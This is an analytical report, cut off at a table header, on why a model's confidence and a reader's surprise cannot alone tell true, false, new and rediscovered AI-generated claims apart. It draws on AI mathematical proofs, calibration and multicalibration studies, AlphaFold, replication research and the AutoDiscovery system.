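The 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released on 6 October can't be placed in the grid as a group. Many came with Lean proofs. The Next Web reported that month, in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, that OpenAI had warned of possible errors in the rest. Quanta Magazine counted 377 results in the release, most of them from a single prompt, according to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. Each result needs its own check and its own literature search.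 In DeepMind's sweep, such searches showed that most of the apparent discoveries were already known.

One result that OpenAI announced that day was a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the most famous open question about prime numbers. Jonathan Keating, an Oxford mathematician, had never expected to see a proof in his lifetime. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, he says that the proof uses many things people had "toyed with" but never put together. The verdict on Problem 1196 was similar, in that old ingredients were combined in a new way.

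On 28 November 2026, Brumfiel reported in NPR's *Did AI just solve a century-old math problem?* that mathematicians were trying to work out whether AI had really solved the problem. The problem is almost certainly the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge had announced a proof of it on 20 November, and on 26 November Brumfiel's *The math community reacts to an AI-generated solution* called the problem a "hypothesis" that AI had verified. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that the zeta function, a formula closely tied to the prime numbers, equals zero only at negative even numbers and at points whose real part is ½.

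Alpöge had developed the proof with an internal version of Claude and released it as about 17 million lines of Lean, without a readable paper. On 21 November the organizations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified the statement and the proof. The same day Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, finished an independent check, which he describes in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic then cut the proof to about 76,000 lines, and the shorter version passed too.

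By the time of NPR's report, there was already very strong evidence that the proof was correct, but nobody could yet explain it. Rubinstein's 265-page working guide still relies on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, a Czech report on the shortened proof, describes two reconstructions of more than a thousand pages each. AI wrote much of both, and no independent person had fully reviewed either. According to the report, no documented fundamental error was known by the end of November. In December, the Clay Institute had not decided whether to award Alpöge the prize, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

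Mathematicians were surprised that someone had a proof of the hypothesis, but hardly any were surprised that it is true, since they had long been proving results that depend on it. In the unit-distance case, the statement itself went against what they believed. A rating of human surprise therefore has to specify whether it applies to the statement or to the claim to have proved it.

On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted another claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Torres reports that readers using AI models found problems in it within hours. Both authors claimed to have proved the same statement, but their claims fared very differently once people checked them.

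Of the unsettled claims, the Riemann proof is the strongest candidate for a confident genuine novelty, because it has passed independent checks and no earlier proof is known. Mathematicians will have to understand the proof before they can tell whether it also contains new ideas or combines a huge number of known ones.

### Ideas that nobody can check yet

Outside mathematics, a new idea may take years of experiments to test, and sometimes nobody knows how to test it. In *Beyond Noise*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied AI-generated ideas that existing evidence can neither confirm nor refute. They asked models to create new scientific concepts in three technical fields, which produced 32,400 outputs, and collected 1,080 human judgments.

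The researchers sorted the outputs by novelty and verifiability to separate "creative synthesis" from "groundless fabrication". A synthesis goes beyond established knowledge but draws on it meaningfully, whereas a fabrication has no such basis. Creative synthesis made up 4.7%, or about 1,500 concepts if that is a share of all the outputs. The figure was consistent across different models, fields, ways of prompting and embeddings, which are numerical representations of meaning used to compare texts.

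The 1,080 judgments could cover at most one output in thirty, so most outputs had to be classified without a person reading them. A well-grounded idea can also be wrong. The 4.7% is some evidence against treating every uncheckable idea as noise, but for these reasons it is not an estimate of how often models produce genuine novelties.

A retrospective test came closer to measuring whether such ideas are any good. Yan and colleagues tested whether models could independently arrive at scientific concepts that had appeared only after the models' training data ended. The models approximated these concepts in controlled settings where the task was to combine existing ones. Recall is an unlikely explanation given the timing, but the researchers already knew which concepts had succeeded, while someone with 1,500 fresh ideas doesn't know which ones to look at. A fairer test would be to store a batch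 of ideas today and count some years later how many of them other scientists had published and confirmed.

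## Why can no confidence threshold separate these cases?

A confidence threshold accepts every claim above a fixed level of confidence and rejects the rest. A researcher with 1,500 AI-generated ideas and time to test fifty might use one to pick the ideas with the highest model confidence. A threshold is good at removing uncertain guesses, but the claims it accepts can still include myths, new mistakes, textbook facts and discoveries, and moving it doesn't separate them.

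### Equal confidence, equal treatment

A threshold sorts claims by confidence alone, so it treats any two claims with the same confidence the same way. Suppose a model is 95% confident that bats hunt at night, that bats are blind, and that a fish-tank heater doubled one household's electricity bill. The claim about hunting is a confident rediscovery, and the one about blindness is an imitative falsehood. The one about the heater is a confident genuine novelty or a confident new falsehood, depending on whether the heater did double the bill. A threshold of 90% accepts all three claims, and a threshold of 96% rejects them all. More elaborate rules based on confidence alone, such as accepting only claims between 60% and 80%, have the same problem.

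A second measure of confidence would help separate some pairs, since a myth and a fact with the same token probability may differ in how consistently the model repeats them. But a myth the model has learned thoroughly can score high on all three measures, so a rule that combines them would accept it too.

This argument shows only that a confidence threshold can't be perfect, which is true of most useful tests. The threshold's practical value depends on how often confident claims are false. If one in a thousand were false, few people would need a better test. On hard questions the rate is much higher, and models make some of these errors even when they are able to give the right answer.

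### Truth doesn't show what is new

A confidence threshold cannot separate rediscoveries from new results, because both are true. Even if a model assigned 100% confidence to every true claim and 0% to every false one, a threshold would remove only the false claims. In Google DeepMind's sweep of the Erdős problems, such a model would have assigned 100% to both the nine answers that people had already found and the four that still seem new.

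Whether a claim is new depends on the written record, which can change while the model and the claim stay the same. Suppose a model proves a theorem on Tuesday that nobody has published. If another mathematician had posted the same proof on Monday, the model's calculations, its confidence and the truth of the theorem could all be the same, but the result would be a rediscovery. Measuring the model can't reveal this unless the model has received Monday's paper.

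A user could ask the model for a second number, its confidence that nobody has published the claim. The model may be wrong about the literature even when the theorem is right. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, which studies curved shapes with the tools of calculus. Eight already had solutions when the list was complete. The model correctly marked three of these as solved but called the other five open, even though their solutions were in print.

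A high threshold may even favour rediscoveries over new ideas. Pretraining trains a model to give high probability to what people often write, and nobody has written the new ideas down yet.

### How 90% overall can hide 54%

A well-calibrated model's confidence shows the risk of error across a whole batch of claims. That might be enough for a user who only wants true claims, new or old, unless the user cares about only part of the batch.

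Take 1,000 invented claims that a model holds at 90%, of which 900 are familiar to people and 100 are surprising.

| | Claims | True | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 900 | 846 | 94% |
| Surprising | 100 | 54 | 54% |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

The model is perfectly calibrated at this confidence level, yet 46 of the 100 surprising claims are false. If 40 of the 54 surprising truths are already in the literature, the reader has to pick out the 14 new ones from among 40 rediscoveries and 46 falsehoods, and all 100 claims have the same confidence.

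The surprising group could do far worse without spoiling the total. If a share *w* of the claims is surprising and the overall accuracy is *c*, the accuracy of the surprising claims is at least

1 − (1 − *c*)/*w*

If a calibrated model assigns 90% confidence to 1,000 claims (*c* = 0.9) and 10% of them are surprising (*w* = 0.1), all 900 familiar claims could be true and all 100 surprising ones false. If half the claims were surprising, at least 80% of the surprising ones would have to be true. Overall calibration therefore guarantees least about surprising claims when they are rare.

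Errors can cancel out this way in practice. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) studied answers from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, together with a separate predictor that estimated how likely each answer was to be right. When the predictor gave answers to computer-security questions a 70% to 80% chance of being right, its average estimate was 76.1%, and 74.7% of the answers were right. The researchers then split these answers by whether the model's written reasoning had considered several plausible options.

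| Model's reasoning | Average estimate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Considered several plausible answers | 75.6% | 50.0% |
| Did not | 76.4% | 90.6% |

These results show that a gap of this size can exist inside a group that looks well calibrated. The predictor had been corrected for each topic, but the average for computer security still hid the difference. Nobody rated how surprising the answers were, so the results don't measure the gap in the invented example.

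### Bayes' rule and the most striking claims

Bayes' rule explains why the same level of confidence can mean different things for different claims. It works with odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 90% corresponds to odds of 9. The prior is the probability that a claim of a given type is true before anyone looks at the model's confidence. Finding out that the model is confident then changes the odds as follows:

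odds after = odds before × P(confident if true) / P(confident if false)

If a model is confident about 90% of true claims and 20% of false ones, it is 4.5 times as likely to be confident about a true claim as about a false one.

| Prior | Odds before | Odds after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 40.5 | about 98% |
| 1% | 0.0101 | 0.0455 | about 4% |

Counting claims gives the same answer for the 1% prior. Of 10,000 such claims, 100 are true, and the model is confident about 90 of them. It is also confident about 1,980 of the 9,900 false ones, so only 90 of its 2,070 confident claims are true. Confidence would raise a 1% prior to 90% only if the model were 891 times as likely to be confident about a true claim as about a false one.

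Different priors could also produce the earlier figures of 94% and 54%. With the same ratio of 4.5, familiar claims would reach 94% from a prior of about 78%, and surprising claims 54% from about 21%. The ratio may differ too, because confidence may be a poorer guide to truth on subjects the model has learned less about.

The prior also changes when people choose which claims to talk about. Somebody who gets 200 confident answers may tell a friend only about the strangest one. People usually find a claim strange because what they know counts against it, so the strangest claims tend to have low priors. Choosing them doesn't change their confidence scores, but it lowers the share of discussed claims that are true. In the invented batch, taking only the surprising claims lowers accuracy from 90% to 54%, and taking the ten strangest of those would probably lower it further. The drop would be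 smaller in a subject where people's expectations are unreliable.

Lists of open problems involve similar selection. A problem that many people have failed to solve is unlikely to have an easy solution, so any new proposed solution has a low prior probability of being correct. That may help explain why more than two-thirds of the graded answers in DeepMind's sweep were wrong even though the system's own verifier had accepted them.

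### Calibration on hard questions

Khaitan and colleagues' main experiment tested a case with a low prior. They asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to choose conjectures that it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and to give a probability for each. The model then worked on the conjectures until 1 September 2026, using web search, computation and several copies running in parallel. The researchers removed the problems that already had solutions and five with faulty statements, which left 87. The model's forecasts implied that it would solve about 54 of these, but it solved nine.

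| Forecast | Problems | Average forecast | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 |

The forecasts still ranked the problems better than chance. A solved problem had a higher forecast than an unsolved one about 71% of the time. With a threshold of 75%, the model would have attempted 17 problems and solved four, a rate of 24% compared with 10% overall. A forecast that high was about 2.7 times as likely for a problem the model went on to solve as for one it didn't. The threshold would have saved a lot of effort but excluded five of the nine successes.

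These forecasts came before the attempts, so they measure something different from confidence in a finished proof. The study also covers only one model and one field, and several of the nine solutions used the same methods, so they are not independent. But Khaitan and colleagues describe a mistake that could easily affect finished proofs too. The model repeatedly treated a plausible way of simplifying a problem as if it were nearly a solution. Its attempt at the problem with a 90% forecast ended in inequalities that it couldn't prove.

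Tests on finished answers show smaller errors in calibration. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol rated its confidence between 90 and 100 out of 100 for almost all its answers. Those ratings averaged about 98, but only about 82% of the answers were right. A threshold of 90 would exclude almost none of its answers. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated in that range under the easier of two conditions and slightly overconfident under the harder one. Under the easier condition, its 20 answers with confidence in the 80s averaged 86 and were right 65% of the time, though 20 answers are too few to say much about the difference.

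*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished questions with four options each. It compared them using the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. Guessing at random and stating 25% every time gives an expected score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as the one human tester at 0.105, but five models scored worse than random guessing.

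The results also varied by type of question. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was far too confident about spatial puzzles and about finding particular words in well-known books. It was slightly underconfident about facts it could not know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Some of these errors would cancel out in an average over all four types.

All these scores also depend on an answer key, which can be wrong. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, and Scale AI publishes each model's calibration error on it, based on the model's stated confidence. For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had experts check the questions and repair the flawed ones. On the text questions whose wording or answer they changed, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14% to 52%, and its calibration error fell from 63 to 28 on a scale where 0 is perfect. Over all the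 text questions, the error fell only from 45 to 36. AI models suggested some of the repairs, which could have tilted the new key towards answers that models tend to give, although experts made the final decisions.

If a model confidently gives a true answer that contradicts the accepted one, a benchmark counts it as an error until somebody corrects the answer key. The benchmark can therefore make the model look badly calibrated on surprising claims that it gets right.

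### Telling taught concepts from invented ones

*Surprise as a Signal for Plasticity and Metacognition* (Mouchon, June 2026) reports a small test of whether a model's confidence at least shows which things are unfamiliar to it. Mouchon built a system around a model that handles both text and images. Users can teach the system a new concept by explaining it once, and it stores the explanation in a separate memory. For each of eight rounds, Mouchon drew 15 taught concepts and 15 untaught ones from a mixture of people, places, technical items and invented terms. Each method's score is how often it ranked a taught concept as more familiar than an untaught one, with 0.5 for chance.

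| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Separate detector that compares the question with the stored memory | 0.966 |
| Model's stated confidence that it knows the answer | 0.618 |
| Model's token probability for "yes, I know" against "no" | 0.292 |

The model's stated confidence was barely useful, and its score fell to 0.51 when the model chose its words with some randomness. Token probability was misleading, since it was higher for the concept nobody had taught in about 71% of pairs. Mouchon's explanation for this, that the model claims to know invented concepts as confidently as real ones, is incomplete because equal confidence would give a score of about 0.5.

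The detector had a large advantage because it could search the memory that held the taught concepts. Its high score doesn't mean that it can recognize true claims or claims that are new to people. Mouchon presents the system as a proof of concept, and 30 concepts per round is a small sample. The test supports the limited conclusion that even a model's familiarity with a concept can be hard to infer from its confidence.

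### Calibration within groups

One response to misleading averages is multicalibration, which requires a model to be calibrated within each of several groups as well as overall. The idea comes from *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017), a paper about fairness, where the groups are parts of a population. Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024), in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, applied it to language models. Ordinary calibration requires that, for every level of confidence *p*,

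P(true, given confidence *p*) = *p*

Multicalibration requires that, for every chosen group *g*,

P(true, given confidence *p* and membership of *g*) = *p*

The groups can overlap, so one question may belong to both "mathematics" and "high-school level". Detommaso and colleagues give the example of a model that is underconfident about the capitals of US states and overconfident about citations to academic papers. Such a model could be perfectly calibrated overall, but not multicalibrated if each subject were a group.

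The basic method starts with a set of answers already marked right or wrong. It finds the combination of group and confidence level with the largest error, taking the number of examples into account, and changes the confidence scores there to the observed accuracy. It repeats this until every remaining error is small. In the invented batch, the method would raise confidence in the 900 familiar claims from 90% to 94% and lower confidence in the 100 surprising ones to 54%.

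Those numbers would be much better calibrated, but they wouldn't separate true claims from false ones within the surprising group. A threshold of 90% would reject all 100 claims, including the 14 new truths, and a threshold of 50% would accept all 100, including the 46 falsehoods. Splitting the group further would help only if someone found a property more common among the true claims than the false ones.

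Even the correction to 54% would take a lot of work. Detommaso and colleagues formed their groups automatically, by clustering similar questions or asking a model yes-or-no questions about them. To form a group of surprising claims, researchers would have to ask people how probable each claim seemed, ideally before anyone knew whether it was true. They would also need a separate group for each audience.

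Researchers would also have to check enough surprising claims to measure their accuracy. Estimating an accuracy of about 54% to within ten percentage points takes roughly 95 checked claims, using the usual 95% confidence interval, and each level of model confidence in each field needs its own estimate. That is a lot of work when each check takes months in a laboratory or two referees per proof. Detommaso and colleagues also warn that the method can overfit small groups, adjusting scores to chance features of the sample.

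*Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (2021) lists similar requirements for correcting any finished model. The checked examples must be fresh, representative and numerous enough, and the correction may need further work if later cases differ from them. Later surprising claims are likely to differ, because each published one makes similar claims less surprising.

The evidence for choosing between methods is mixed. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) reports an example in which ordinary calibration improved the overall scores but slightly worsened the errors hidden within groups. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) cites tests in which models trained for ordinary calibration were better multicalibrated than models with a separate correction, which requires setting aside some of the data.

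Fedorova and colleagues had a model label features of the written reasoning, such as expressions of doubt or a second check of a step, and grouped answers by these features. Adding these groups to the topic groups reduced the Brier score by 4.5% to 15% on four sets of questions. Using the reasoning groups alone also improved calibration across topics, even though the correction had no information about the topics. Features of the reasoning might similarly be an easier substitute for measuring human surprise, but Fedorova and colleagues did not test that.

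### The AlphaFold objection

The best evidence for relying on confidence comes from AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the three-dimensional structures of proteins and other molecules. It gives each part of a predicted structure a confidence score, and biologists use these scores to decide which predictions to rely on, even for structures that nobody has determined by experiment. If confidence can screen out errors there, it seems too pessimistic to rule this out for other new claims.

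Rathkopf (2025), in *Hallucination, reliability, and the role of generative AI in science*, defends this kind of screening. AlphaFold 3 can produce plausible structure in parts of a protein that have no fixed shape. It often gives these regions low confidence scores and draws them as loose strands, so a biologist knows not to rely much on the shape. According to Rathkopf, predictions with high scores have held up remarkably well in later experiments.

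Much of this success comes from how AlphaFold learns its scores. Rathkopf's main text describes the score as a measure of agreement among repeated predictions, but his footnote is more exact. One part of the network learns to estimate how far the distances between atoms in a prediction will be from the true distances. It trains on many structures that scientists have measured, and so learns which kinds of prediction tend to be wrong. It can then score a prediction for a protein whose structure has not been measured. Agreement alone would not guard against these errors, since a model can repeat the same mistake.

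Physics is a second source of support. AlphaFold's training penalizes impossible arrangements, such as atoms that are too close together or bonds of the wrong length. Scientists established the rules behind these penalties largely without the structures in AlphaFold's training data, and the same rules apply to proteins nobody has examined. A protein can therefore be new to science and still resemble the cases on which the confidence score was reliable.

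GenCast, Google DeepMind's weather forecasting system, provides another way to test confidence. It produces many forecasts for the same period, and forecasters should expect larger errors where the forecasts spread widely. Rathkopf reports that the ratio of this spread to the actual forecast error stayed close to 1, as it should in a well-calibrated system. Anyone can check a two-week forecast two weeks later, so developers soon find out if the ratio has changed.

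Rathkopf also explains why confidence should not simply measure similarity to the training data. He discusses a filter by Aithal and colleagues that treats an output as a hallucination if the model gives it a very low probability density, meaning that outputs like it are very rare in the distribution the model learned. In artificial tests with known rules, the filter removed 95% of the hallucinations and kept most of the valid outputs. But in science, an output unlike anything in the training data may be a mistake or a discovery. If hallucination were defined as departure from the data, every discovery would count as a hallucination, and the filter would discard nearly all discoveries.

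AlphaFold's score avoids this by estimating error in the structure itself, so an unusual structure can still get a high score. Rathkopf considers errors dangerous when they mislead researchers and nobody can anticipate them. He calls these errors corrosive hallucinations. Confidence scores help when they make errors easier to anticipate, even if the errors remain.

The objection therefore refutes the claim that confidence is useless for anything new, but not the argument about thresholds. Some errors still get high scores, and a high score doesn't show whether another laboratory has already determined the structure. A prediction about an unmeasured structure can also be new without being surprising, since biologists may have had no particular expectation about its shape. Experiments that confirm such predictions are weak evidence about how the score would perform on structures that specialists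 thought were impossible.

AlphaFold's conditions are also hard to transfer to a general-purpose language model. Rathkopf leaves open whether such a model could become equally reliable, and his analysis excludes pure mathematics. A chatbot may answer a question about protein folding and then one about medieval law, so developers have no single set of measured answers for learning how often it is wrong. For open conjectures, they would need many completed attempts, including failures, with reliable verdicts. Khaitan and colleagues' 87 problems supplied only nine successes.

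## Does human surprise supply what confidence lacks?

When a chatbot tells a homeowner that the fish-tank heater doubled the electricity bill, the homeowner's surprise adds information missing from the chatbot's confidence score, because it comes from things the homeowner knows and the model may not, such as the size of the tank and the age of the fridge. A reader who uses both the surprise and the confidence score might judge the claim better than with either alone.

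### What surprise is evidence of

Surprise shows that a claim conflicts with what a person already believes. It counts against the claim only if those beliefs are mostly right, which they usually are when the person knows the subject well. For example, someone who has lived on a street for thirty years has good reason to doubt a chatbot's claim that there is a hospital on it.

In the invented batch of 1,000 claims with 90% confidence, 94% of the familiar claims were true but only 54% of the surprising ones. A reader could detect this difference only through surprise, because the model's confidence was the same for both groups.

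Surprise does poorly as a filter, though, even in this batch. A reader who accepts only the familiar claims raises accuracy from 90% to 94%. The reader avoids 46 surprising falsehoods but accepts 54 familiar ones, and rejects 54 truths, including all 14 new ones. This filter rejects every confident genuine novelty, because such claims are surprising by definition.

The familiar falsehoods also make it risky to treat a reader's reaction as an independent check on the model's claim. Suppose a claim starts at even odds, the model's confidence multiplies the odds by 4.5, and a reader's lack of surprise multiplies them by 3. If the two signals are independent, the odds become 13.5, a probability of about 93%. But if the reader and the model both learned the claim from similar text, the reader's reaction adds almost no evidence, and the probability stays near 82%.

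Surprise is more useful for deciding which claims to check. The entropy formula that measures a model's doubt can also measure how much a reader would learn from a check. Checking a claim with a 94% chance of being true would provide 0.23 nats of information, while checking one with a 54% chance would provide 0.69, three times as much. A reader with time for only a few checks should therefore choose the surprising claims, if errors in all the claims would be equally harmful.

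### Do surprising findings hold up?

Scientists have tested whether surprising findings are less reliable, but in research published by people rather than in AI claims. *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) reported 100 replications of studies published in three leading psychology journals in 2008. The teams used the original materials where they could, and usually had the original researchers review their plans. If all 97 positive findings had been true and accurately measured, about 89 should have reached statistical significance again. Only 35 did, and the average effect was about half its original size.

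The project also compared replication success with properties of the original studies, including a rating of how surprising each effect was. In the table, a negative correlation means higher values went with fewer successful replications. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as strong as the one observed if there were no real effect, so a lower p-value means stronger evidence.

| Property of the original study | Correlation with successful replication |
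|---|---|
| p-value | −0.327 |
| Effect size | 0.304 |
| Surprise | −0.244 |
| Importance | −0.105 |
| Experience and expertise of the team | −0.072 |

Surprising findings replicated less often, but the correlation was modest, at −0.244. If half of the findings had counted as surprising, that correlation would mean replication rates of about 24% for surprising findings and 48% for the rest. A finding that failed to replicate would then be about 1.75 times as likely to be surprising as one that replicated. In the invented batch, a false claim is more than seven times as likely to be surprising as a true one, so if psychology is any guide, that example greatly overstates how well surprise identifies false claims.

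With only 97 findings, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.05 to −0.42. It also depends on how success is defined. The correlation was −0.241 when the replication teams judged whether they had reproduced the effect, but a weaker −0.113 when success meant that the original effect size fell within the replication's 95% confidence interval.

Only 25% of the effects in social psychology replicated, compared with 50% in cognitive psychology. If the social findings also tended to be more surprising, part of the correlation between surprise and replication would reflect the difference between the two fields.

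A failed replication doesn't prove that a finding was false, either. The Open Science Collaboration reported that its project had established no effects as true and none as false. *What Should Researchers Expect When They Replicate Studies?* argues that imprecise original results are compatible with a wide range of replication results, and that the project's overall outcome may be about what one would expect statistically. The correlation is therefore a decent reason to check surprising psychology findings more, but poor evidence that any particular one is wrong.

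### Surprise and scientific impact

Ignoring surprising claims would also mean missing some influential work. Shi and Evans (2023), in *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact*, analysed tens of millions of research papers and patents. They built a model to predict which keywords would appear together and which journals a paper would cite. Papers and patents with combinations that were unlikely according to the model were more likely to be among the most cited 10%.

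The measure captures unusual combinations of ideas, such as GPT-5.4's use of an old formula on Erdős Problem 1196. It doesn't capture how improbable the conclusion seemed, since a paper can combine keywords in an unexpected way and still reach the conclusion readers expected.

Too much novelty may not help, however. *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* examined 17.9 million papers and found that the most influential work was mostly very conventional, with a few unusual combinations mixed in. Such papers were twice as likely as others to be highly cited. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, counted a paper as novel if it cited combinations of journals that no earlier paper had cited together. They say that research exploring unknown territory has more potential for major impact, but that its impact is also more uncertain.

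Citations measure attention, and a false finding can be cited often, including by scientists who tried and failed to replicate it. *Generating interesting scientific ideas using knowledge graphs and LLMs*, which uses expected citations to judge ideas, says that they don't fully capture scientific value. The replication and citation results are compatible, since surprising work could be wrong more often and also matter more when it is right. Surprise could therefore lead a cautious reader to drop a claim and an ambitious one to test it first.

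### How AutoDiscovery measures surprise

Agarwal and colleagues cite the link between surprise and impact as a reason for building AutoDiscovery, their automated research system. It asks the model for *n* true-or-false judgements of a hypothesis before an experiment on existing data and *n* more afterwards. If the model answers "true" *k* times before seeing the results and *m* times after, its average belief is

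before: (1 + *k*) / (2 + *n*)

after: (1 + *k* + *m*) / (2 + 2*n*)

The 1 and 2 come from starting with one imaginary "true" and one imaginary "false", so that a short run of identical answers doesn't produce complete certainty. The system records a surprise if the average crosses 0.5.

A made-up example is the hypothesis that fish evolve faster in warmer rivers. Before the experiment, the model answers "true" 24 times out of 30, so its belief is 25/32, or 0.78. Given the results, it answers "true" only 3 times out of 30. The combined belief is 28/62, or 0.45, which counts as a surprise. If the model had answered "true" 9 times, the combined belief would have been 34/62, or 0.55, and the system would have recorded no surprise, even though the model rejected the hypothesis in 21 of the 30 later answers.

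The system keeps the earlier answers in the total because the model's answers after reading new evidence otherwise don't reflect its earlier belief. In one check, GPT-4o's belief that health strongly predicts lifespan started at 0.96. It fell to 0.51 after the model read 25 statements for the hypothesis and 25 against. Including the earlier answers gave 0.74.

The size of a surprise depends on the whole spread of the model's belief, which the system represents as a curve over the values from 0 to 1. With *p*₀ as the curve before the experiment and *p*₁ as the curve after it, the size is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

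surprise = ∫ *p*₁(*θ*) ln [*p*₁(*θ*) / *p*₀(*θ*)] d*θ*

In the fish example, this is about 7.6 nats. In February 2026 the researchers replaced this measure with the simpler change in average belief. They also switched from yes-or-no answers to five options, from "definitely false" to "definitely true", because a model that leans only moderately towards "true" may say "true" nearly every time.

### Did the model's surprises surprise people?

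To find out whether people were surprised too, Agarwal and colleagues ran the search with four rewards. One was the shift in belief. For the other three, they asked the model whether the hypothesis was surprising, interesting or useful. They then pooled 1,620 of the resulting hypotheses from four datasets, and three people rated each one.

| What the search rewarded | How often the hypotheses surprised people |
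|---|---|
| Shift in the model's belief | 67% |
| Model says it is useful | 21% |
| Model says it is interesting | 15% |
| Model says it is surprising | 11% |

The gap between 67% and 11% is far too large to be chance. It suggests that a shift in a model's belief is a much better guide to human surprise than the model's self-reported surprise. But each figure describes a different set of hypotheses, so the table doesn't compare two predictions about the same claim.

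The researchers used Prolific, a website for finding study participants, to recruit raters with a master's degree or doctorate in mathematics, computing, engineering or natural science. A chemist could therefore have rated hypotheses about economics. The median rater spent 20 minutes on 20 hypotheses, answering four questions about each. None of the questions was directly about surprise, so the researchers apparently inferred it by comparing a rater's belief in the hypothesis with the experimental result. Raters who knew the subject well were surprised about as often as those who didn't (62% and 64%).

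The larger limitation is that the paper describes all 1,620 hypotheses as surprises for the model. The study therefore gives no estimate of how often people are surprised by claims the model already believed, which include both confident genuine novelties and confident new falsehoods. AutoDiscovery looks for results that contradict the model's earlier belief, and in most of its surprises, a hypothesis that had seemed plausible did not fit the data.

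AutoDiscovery also tests each hypothesis before it measures the surprise, so the 67% can't show whether surprising claims tend to be true. Two annotators judged about 98% of a sample of 175 experiments valid, which suggests the tests were sound. But these experiments all used one dataset, and a valid experiment can still give a misleading result by chance. A search through 500 hypotheses will produce some flukes, and rewarding surprise makes the system more likely to pick them. The most surprising findings would therefore need a second test on new data.

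### Surprise that wears off

The original system also judged each hypothesis as if the model had learned nothing from the previous ones, a weakness that Agarwal and colleagues address in their June 2026 follow-up. Experts reviewed hypotheses that AutoDiscovery had recorded as surprising alongside similar findings from earlier in the search. They judged that the earlier findings largely implied 29.54% of the surprises in neuroscience and 25% of those in social science.

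The percentages come from small samples, 13 of 44 hypotheses and 8 of 32, so the true rates could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 45%. The paper also describes the judgement inconsistently. Its introduction says that earlier discoveries "substantially implied" these hypotheses, but a later section makes the much weaker claim that the earlier evidence would be informative. The appendix that should describe the expert study is still a placeholder.

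A larger test on a model supports the same conclusion. In runs of 200 hypotheses, GPT-5-mini produced about 85 surprises on average when it judged each hypothesis alone. When the researchers also showed it the 25 most similar earlier findings, there were about 32 fewer surprises overall, a drop of 37%. The earlier findings removed just over half of the original surprises but created new ones equal to 16% of the original number.

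The hypotheses and experimental results were the same in both conditions, so the difference in surprise did not come from a difference in truth. Similarly, when a person reads a long list of a model's claims, a claim near the end may seem familiar only because earlier ones prepared the reader for it. If those earlier claims were false, the reader has less reason to trust that familiarity.

### Which cases both axes leave together

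A reader who knows both confidence and surprise can tell more cases apart than one who knows only confidence. Confidence alone divides the eight cases from the start of the report into two groups of four, which leaves 12 pairs that a reader can't tell apart. Adding surprise divides them into four groups of two, which leaves only four such pairs. Each remaining pair consists of a true case and a false one.

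| What the reader knows | If the claim is true | If the claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| Confident and familiar | Confident rediscovery | Imitative falsehood |
| Confident and surprising | Confident genuine novelty, or a rediscovery these people did not know | Confident new falsehood |
| Uncertain and familiar | Uncertain guess that is right | Uncertain guess that is wrong |
| Uncertain and surprising | Uncertain guess that is right | Uncertain guess that is wrong |

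Measuring confidence and surprise more precisely would not separate every true claim from every false one. Four AI systems claimed to have solved First Proof's Problem 2. Their claims were equally surprising before the referees read the proofs, and the systems could have been equally confident, but one of the proofs was wrong.

Even when surprise separates two cases, it can mislead. "Bats are blind" is familiar but false, while the claim about the fish-tank heater is surprising but true in one of the two homes. A reader who trusts the familiar claim and doubts the surprising one gets both wrong. The same rule gives the right answers for "Bats hunt at night", which is true, and for the heater claim in the other home, where it is false.

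The eight cases form eight pairs of a true case and a false case with equal confidence. Both cases are equally surprising in four of these pairs, while the true case is more surprising in two and the false case in two. The grid therefore gives no reason to count surprise for or against a claim. Whether surprise should count depends on how many real claims fall under each case. The psychology replications suggest that surprising claims are somewhat more likely to fail, but nobody has shown that the same ratio applies to claims from AI models.

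A confident, surprising and true claim may be new or a rediscovery. Asking more people can help, because one of them may recognize it, as another user of Bloom's site did with Barreto's solution to Problem 333. But a claim that surprises everyone asked may already have been published, as the solutions to ten "open" Erdős problems had been before GPT-5 found them.

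## Which checks tell the cases apart?

A model's confidence and a person's surprise are not enough to tell whether a claim is true or whether a result is new. Each question needs a separate check that provides evidence on that question.

| Cases to tell apart | Check | How it typically fails |
|---|---|---|
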